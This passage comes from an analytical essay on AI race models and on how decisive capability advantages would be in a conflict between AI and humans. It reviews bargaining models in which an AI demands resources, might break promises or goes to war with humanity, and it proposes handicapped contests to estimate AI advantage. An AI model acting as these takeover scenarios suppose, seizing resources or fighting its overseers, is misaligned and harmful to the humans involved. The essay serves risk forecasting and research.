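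*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance always wins, as in an all-pay auction. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the teams' *enmity*, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is the fraction of the prize's value that a team misses out on if its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.9, a leader 0.45 units ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a leader 0.9 units ahead chooses complete safety. Two equal teams choose no safety, because either would lose if it were even slightly more careful than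 the other, so disaster is certain.

That last result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this assumption with the difference form. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that both sides choose maximum safety as decisiveness approaches zero.

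In the model, decisiveness can determine whether secrecy raises or lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this happens only if the decisiveness parameter (k here, m in their paper) is above about 6. Below that, making capabilities public reduces the risk, because teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

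A team that gives up all its safety multiplies its odds of winning by about 400 when k is 6, but by only 2.7 when k is 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that k is hard to measure. They expect it to be low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas, and high when a new technology builds on an existing one.

As an illustration, they describe the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates were much more precise, and the United States then spent heavily and took more risks. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised the stakes regardless of any change in k.

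*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has no decisiveness parameter, but its assumptions imply how much a lead helps. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide when to use it. The state that uses the more capable version gets the first attempt at winning, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt fails without causing a disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology always wins if it gets an attempt.

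In one example, the leader's first attempt could have an 80% chance of winning, a 15% chance of causing a disaster and a 5% chance of having no effect. The laggard would get an attempt only in that last 5% of cases, and would then win 35% of the time. The leader would therefore be about 46 times as likely as the laggard to win in that period, although it was only one step ahead.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses the ratio form. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the least careful developer determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, because a more careful one could gain strength by matching the least careful, without adding any risk.

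The developers keep loosening restrictions until the loss of safety from going further reaches a threshold proportional to m. Suppose there are two developers, and each values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If m is 1, they stop once making the technology 1% stronger would cut everyone's chance of survival by at least 0.024%. If m is 100, the threshold is 2.4%. When m is high enough, they impose no restrictions, however little they value winning.

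Race models also disagree for reasons unrelated to decisiveness. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, but Polborn found that two developers are worse than three or more. In Polborn's model, a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals.

### Halving and doubling decisiveness

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two countries would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. A country that races gains 0.15 units of capability over one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If both countries pause or both race, the leader's odds of winning are exp(Δ/σ), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is uncertainty. This is the difference form with k = 1/σ, so as σ approaches zero, the leader's probability of winning approaches 1, however small its lead.

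The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable countries that each get nothing if the other wins. Their decisions depend on C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely. The paper uses 0.1 and 0.2 as illustrative values of σ.

| σ | k | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
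| 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.2 | 53 |

If k is 10 and C is 3, each country wants to pause only if it expects the other to pause, so a moratorium requires trust. If k is 5, with C still at 3, each wants to pause whatever the other does. If C is 2, trust is enough for a moratorium when k is 10, but when k is 20, each country prefers to race even if it is sure that the other will pause.

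In the paper's formula, σ measures how much luck affects which country wins. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formula doesn't represent this uncertainty, because one of the countries always wins. If there were some chance that nobody could build superintelligence, whatever the countries chose, every threshold in the table would stay the same, so doubts about whether superintelligence is possible are no reason to choose a high σ.

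### Decisiveness fitted to an assumed race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the difference form to the dates on which three AI labs would build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by exp(κ), where κ is the decisiveness parameter. Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

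Gan chooses κ to fit an assumed race instead of measuring it. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Labs racing at that speed pass up a benefit from each month of delay equal to 8.3% on Gan's scale of hazard. Impatience and each lab's considering only a third of the risk it adds would together explain passing up just 0.75%. Gan sets κ so that competition for the prize explains the rest.

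Gan acknowledges that this calibration largely determines in advance how much of the labs' extra incentive to race comes from the contest. It also fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of the total value at stake, which Gan assumes is a half. If the share were a quarter, κ would have to be 0.15, and a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds by 6 instead of 2.5. The labs would race at the same speed in both cases, so we couldn't infer how decisive a lead is from that speed, even if we measured it perfectly.

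Halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49% and lengthens development to 29 months. Doubling it raises the probability only to 81%, because labs then use 95% of their computing power for research, which is the maximum. If κ is zero, the probability is 12%, compared with 6% if all three labs follow the common rule that maximises their total payoff. The conclusion that labs race too fast therefore holds whatever the value of κ, though κ affects the size of the problem.

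### Bargains that depend on who would win

Decisiveness can matter even if AI and humans never fight, because what each side could gain by fighting affects what it will accept in a peaceful deal. In Goldstein's bargaining model, two sides divide a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction d of the pot and the winner takes the rest, so a side with probability p of winning expects to get p(1 − d) of the pot by fighting. It will reject any deal that gives it less.

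Suppose war would destroy 20% of the pot and an AI has three times humans' effective input. The ratio form then gives these limits on a deal:

| m | AI's chance of winning | Least the AI will accept | Least humans will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 51% | 29% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 72% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 79% | 1% |

Some deal is always possible if the sides agree on p, because avoiding war saves a fifth of the pot. Goldstein argues that AI and humans are unusually likely to disagree about p, partly because they have never fought a war. They could disagree even if they measured each other's strength perfectly. If both knew that R was 3, but the AI believed m was 2 and humans believed it was 0.5, the AI would demand at least 72% of the pot and humans at least 29%. These demands total 101%, so no deal would satisfy both sides.

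Such a disagreement matters less when the AI is far stronger. If R is 1,000, the AI's chance of winning is 97% with m = 0.5 and almost 100% with m = 2, so the two sides' demands are compatible. But Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident because they don't think of AI as a real opponent. If humans were certain of winning, they would demand 80% of the pot, and they could not reach a deal with an AI that put its own chance of winning above 25%.

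Decisiveness also affects whether humans would start a war to stop an AI from growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a third of humans' effective input this year and will have three times humans' input next year. The two sides divide a pot worth 100 each year, and a war this year would destroy a fifth of both pots and give the winner the rest. If m is 2, humans would win 90% of the time, so war is worth 144 to them. Peace is worth at most 108, which is all of this year's pot plus the 8 they could still secure next year by threatening war, so humans would fight even if the AI offered them everything it could this year.

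If m is 0.5, war is worth 101 to humans and peace could be worth up to 129, so a deal is possible. If m is 1, both are worth 120. A binding promise about next year's division could prevent war in all three cases, but Goldstein doubts that humans could trust an AI to keep a promise once it had become much stronger.

Goldstein's analysis covers AIs of roughly human power and sets aside vastly stronger ones, which would lose almost nothing by fighting. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) considers what happens as AI approaches that level of strength. Bargaining guarantees humans only what they would get if no deal were reached, which may be less than they had before AI existed. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if it needs what they supply or they can inflict large enough losses on it.

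The leverage humans get from their labor depends on how much an AI would lose without it, not on who would win a fight. If an AI would lose 30% of its output without human workers, it will give up at most 30% of its resources to keep them, however capable it is.

The second kind depends on decisiveness, although Mohseni assumes the costs of conflict instead of deriving them from a contest success function. Suppose an AI no longer needs humans, and humans need 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. In Mohseni's model, the AI will agree to give them that much only if a conflict would cost it more than 5% of its potential output on average. If defeat would cost the AI everything and victory would cost it nothing, it will agree only if humans have more than a 5% chance of winning.

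Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable. This is true in the ratio form, but the speed depends on m. If m is 2, humans' chance of winning falls to 5% when the AI has 4.4 times their effective input. The AI needs 19 times their effective input if m is 1, and 361 times if m is 0.5.

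## How could decisiveness be estimated for AI against humans?

Researchers could estimate m by having AI systems compete against people many times with different amounts of resources. Let r be the AI's resources divided by humans', and A the AI's effectiveness multiplier divided by humans'. The capability ratio R is then A × r. (In this section, R compares the AI with humans, so it can be below 1.) Taking logarithms in the ratio form gives a straight line:

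ln(odds) = m·ln(r) + m·ln(A)

Logistic regression finds the line that makes the recorded wins and losses most probable. The line's slope is m, and its intercept, m·ln(A), is the logarithm of the AI's odds when resources are equal. Dividing the intercept by m gives the logarithm of A.

Suppose an AI wins 90% of games when its budget equals the humans' and 50% when its budget is a third of theirs. Tripling its budget raises its odds from 1 to 9, and 3^m = 9, so the decisiveness m is 2. The AI matches the humans with a third of their budget, so each unit of its budget is as effective as three of theirs, and A is 3.

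### Why the AI needs a handicap

An experiment that always gave both sides the same budget couldn't separate m from A, because every row of this table would give the same 90% win rate.

| A | m | AI wins with equal resources | With a third | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.5 | 90% | 84% | 47% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 75% | 8% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 50% | 0.1% |

Giving the AI fewer resources than humans makes it possible to estimate A and m separately. The AI breaks even with 1/81 of humans' resources in the top row, 1/9 in the middle row and 1/3 in the bottom row. The break-even handicap gives A, and how quickly the win rate changes around that point gives m.

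Estimating m and A doesn't take many games. If A is 3 and m is 2, an AI with a sixth of the humans' budget wins 20% of the time, and one with two thirds wins 80%. A hundred games at each of these budgets would typically narrow m to between about 1.5 and 2.5, and A to between about 2.5 and 3.6. Lopsided games are much less useful, because estimating the logarithm of the odds equally precisely takes about 25 times as many games when one side wins 99% of them as when the sides are even.

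Experimenters won't know the break-even handicap in advance. They could look for it by cutting the AI's budget after each win and raising it after each loss. They could then run the main experiment with fixed budgets above and below the break-even level.

### When one side always wins

If the AI never loses, no statistical method can set an upper limit on its advantage from the match results. Jia and colleagues explain this with a condition that L. R. Ford published in 1957. However the contestants are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If one group has won every match against the other, each doubling of its members' estimated strengths makes the results more probable.

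Suppose an AI wins 300 games in a row at R = 10. If its true chance of losing each game were 1%, it would have only a 5% chance of such a streak, so we can be fairly confident that the true upset rate is below about 1%. The AI's odds are then at least about 99 to 1, which makes m at least about 2. The streak would have a 74% chance if m were 3 and a 97% chance if m were 4, and it would be certain in an all-pay auction, so the results give no reason to prefer m = 3 to m = 300.

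Even estimating the lower limit requires knowing R. If the AI had ten times the resources and was ten times as effective per unit, R would be 100, and the same streak would show only that m was above about 1.

Without a handicap, raising the lower limit on m from 2 to 3 takes about 3,000 straight wins. Handicapping the AI would require far fewer games. With R reduced to 1.5, the AI should win about 69 games in 100 if m is 2 and 84 if m is 4, so 100 games would usually be enough to tell which value was closer.

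Intermediate opponents can also help compare people with a strong program, even if people always lose to it. This works if people sometimes beat a weaker program that sometimes beats the strong one. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares people and language models through their results against the same programmed opponents. The strongest models won more often than people did, apparently because they spotted the opponents' patterns sooner. People's win rates eventually became similar to the models', so a short contest would give a higher A than a long one.

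This approach assumes that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. That assumption failed badly for the Go programs that lost to a weak adversary, so some direct contests would still be necessary.

### Problems with existing records

Most data on contests don't come from experiments, and Jia and colleagues describe several ways such data can mislead. Researchers can rarely observe effort, so they use proxies, such as casualties in civil wars or numbers of soldiers in battles. Random errors in a proxy flatten the fitted line and make m look too low. If the errors in ln(r) vary as much as ln(r) itself, the estimate of m falls to half its true value or less.

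Economists sometimes correct for this with an *instrumental variable*, which affects the result only by changing a side's input. Studies of civil conflict have used rainfall. In an experiment, a randomly assigned budget can serve as the instrument, even if some teams don't spend all of it.

Results so far can also change how hard each side tries. In basketball, coaches rest their best players when a game is practically decided, and a team sure of its place in the standings may stop trying hard. One NBA study therefore left out late-season games and games in which a team led by at least 20 points after three quarters. But leaving out the most one-sided games probably makes strength look less decisive than it is. Experimenters can avoid the problem by fixing each side's resources before play starts, although they then can't learn how much each side would choose to commit.

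For a forecast about AI and humanity, the contests used to estimate decisiveness should include human teams and organisations, because bad coordination is part of what needs measuring. The economist Uwe Sunde instead recommends contests between two individuals, because teams coordinate badly and their members free-ride, which is good advice for testing a theory of individual effort.

An AI's effort is hard to observe too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design machine-learning experiments and found that one model used computing power about 1.4 times as efficiently when forced to think more between experiments. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Still, an AI that seems weak in a contest may just have had poor instructions or not been trying.

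### Contests that look the same until the mismatch is large

The form of the function is harder to identify than m, as the conflicting comparisons from the 1960s showed. Jia and colleagues also cite a 1990 comparison using 1986 National League baseball results, which found that changing the assumption about luck made hardly any difference.

An experiment can settle part of this by changing the size of the contest. In Hwang's integrated form, multiplying both sides' resources by ten multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 10^(1−ρ). If the stronger side wins 75% of small contests, then with ten times the resources on both sides it still wins 75% in the ratio form (ρ = 1), but it wins 80% if ρ is 0.9 and 99.998% in the difference form (ρ = 0). A few dozen games would be enough to rule out the difference form, but telling 75% from 80% would take several hundred at each size.

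Estimating the odds at extreme capability ratios is a bigger problem. Deng and colleagues mention a variant in which a fair coin toss decides a fixed fraction of contests, whatever each side commits. The table compares three forms that all give the weaker side a 20% chance at 2 to 1: the ratio form (m = 2), a version in which a coin toss decides 2% of contests, and one in which the logarithm of luck follows a normal distribution.

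| R | Ratio form | With some coin tosses | Normal luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 390 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 quadrillion |

*The weaker side's chance of winning*

Telling the ratio form from the version with coin tosses would take about 50,000 games at 3 to 1, but only about 750 at 10 to 1. So although close contests are best for estimating m, experimenters should also run some mismatches to see whether upsets stop becoming rarer. A streak of 300 wins at 1,000 to 1 would be good evidence against a floor of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a floor of 1 in 10,000, which could still matter a great deal if the stakes were human survival.

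### Studies that come close

The closest existing estimate of A comes from Jaffe and Sherburn. In their study, an AI model or a human expert chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent always carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics chip. They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard.

They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. This is identification by handicap, since it finds how much less computing time the model could have had and still tied. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

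That number depends heavily on the conditions. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts the model was compared with could see their scores. Opus 5.5's multiplier would be far higher if the input were money, because its attempts cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123. It would also be higher against a typical expert than against the best one.

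The study doesn't estimate m, but its multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, and that variation would lower m in a contest on a randomly chosen task. If one standard deviation of the variation were a factor of ten, m for computing time would be only about 0.8, even if nothing else were left to chance. For the best models, the multiplier has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, so an estimate of it that took six months to produce could be too low by a factor of four when it appeared.

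*RuleSmith* (2026) allows a rough estimate of m for the size of an AI model. In a strategy game between an empire and nomads, people won 55 of 60 games against a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and 48 of 60 against one with 8 billion. The AI's odds rose from 5/55 to 12/48, or 2.75-fold, for a fourfold increase in size. That gives

m = ln(2.75) / ln(4) ≈ 0.73

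If the same slope continued, a model with about 53 billion parameters would break even. But the 95% confidence interval for m runs from about −0.1 to 1.5, so the results are consistent with size making no difference. The interval should probably be wider, because the same few people played all the games.

Other studies compare people with AI on equal terms, so they can't separate A from m. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran Colonel Blotto tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. More than 200 people took part, and they took all of the top ten places even when several language models joined. Repeating the tournament with 110, 120 or 150 trips for the AI would show how large an advantage it needs to compete with people. The human entrants hardly changed their strategies when AI joined, which suggests that people may not adapt to AI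 opponents without practice.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with GPT-5. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the gains from the deal when bargaining over the price of a property. In a job negotiation with several issues, it got 46.2%, which wasn't significantly different from half. To rank AI models against each other, Zhu and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that adjusts for each side's role and for who speaks first. The property result also needs an adjustment for role, because the students were always the sellers and part of GPT-5's success could have come from being the buyer.

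Estimating how often an AI would beat humans requires knowing how much results vary, as well as their averages. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players in the Beer Game, a business simulation, with AI agents. In this game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much beer to order every week and try to keep their total costs low despite delays. The best AI set-up had costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower on average, but the worst of its 30 runs cost 8,644, more than twice its own average and well above the students' average of roughly 5,900. Estimating how often it would beat a student team would also require knowing how much the students' results varied.

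Long and colleagues also found that limiting agents' spending reduced GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, because it prevented panic buying. A contest success function assumes that more input never hurts, but here a budget cut intended as a handicap would have helped the agent. Experimenters therefore need to check that each resource helps before using it to estimate m.

Evidence from wargames is weaker. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) gave the best AI model, GPT-4.1, 60.0 points for its strategies, compared with 45.0 for regular players, 80.7 for professionals and 92.3 for elite players. These scores don't measure how often one player would beat another, and GPT-4.1 is now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which language models were much more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behavior also depended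 strongly on the scenario's wording, so a win rate from a single scenario could be misleading.

### A programme of contests

A better programme would use several kinds of contest and vary what each side has in all of them.

| Contest | Resources to vary | Time or information to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Business simulation | Starting money, number of workers | Amount of market data |
| Negotiation | What each side gets if there is no deal | What each side knows about the other's alternatives |
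| Wargame | Troops and supplies | Minutes per turn, how much of the map is visible |
| Cyber defence on an isolated network | Number of defenders, computing power | Hours to prepare, knowledge of the attacker's tools |

Varying resources and time independently would give each its own exponent:

ln(odds) = b + m₁·ln(money ratio) + m₂·ln(time ratio)

If m₁ were 1 and m₂ were 0.5, a side with half the money would need four times as much time to make up for it. Adding a term for the product of the two logarithms would test whether money matters more to a side that has plenty of time. In fast games, experimenters could also limit the AI to a human rate of actions per minute, which would separate its speed from the quality of its plans.

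Humans should compete in separate trials with no AI help, with a weaker AI as an adviser, and with a copy of the AI they are facing. The value of A would probably be much smaller in the last case, and that value is more relevant if people would have trustworthy AI on their side in a conflict.

Some human teams should get only one attempt, while others should be allowed to practise first against a fixed copy of the AI. Comparing them would show how much of humans' success depends on finding a weakness through trial and error. The experiments would also need several AI models and many different teams, because 200 games by the same ten teams contain much less information about people in general than one game each by 200 teams.

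### From bounded contests to open conflict

A precise estimate from one kind of contest would not justify a precise forecast about another. Suppose ten kinds of contest gave values of m that averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Running more games of each kind would make the average more precise but would not narrow the likely range for an eleventh kind. At R = 10, the AI's chance of winning would be 76% with m at 0.5 and 97% with m at 1.5, which are one standard deviation either side of the average.

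Small changes in the rules can matter as much as a change of game. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested software agents that negotiate for customers. An agent trained only in one-on-one negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents were competing for the same scarce demand. Training it alongside rivals solved that problem, but the agent then failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data. One-on-one tests would have missed both failures.

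Successful predictions would be the best justification for applying an estimate to untested kinds of contest. Researchers could estimate A and m from business simulations and negotiations, then publish a forecast for a wargame at several handicaps before running it. If such forecasts were usually right, the researchers could relax the rules step by step, letting teams recruit outsiders, deceive each other, acquire resources during the contest or choose what kind of contest to fight. Estimates that stayed stable as the contests became longer and less restricted would deserve some trust in a conflict with no rules at all. If they kept rising or falling instead, the trend would at least show whether the simpler contests had given estimates that were too low or too high.

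Knowing why the weaker side wins would also help, because a much stronger AI might have fewer small accidents but still have a hidden flaw.

Even the results of millions of games wouldn't be enough to estimate decisiveness in a real conflict between AI and humans, because games leave out many of the moves that could decide one. Players can't usually cut off their opponent's electricity or persuade the referee to take their side. They also have much less at stake, so their behaviour may not show how hard either side would fight for survival.

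Bounded contests also can't provide an estimate of r, because the experimenters choose its value. Estimating what an AI would control at the start of a real conflict would require studying the economy.
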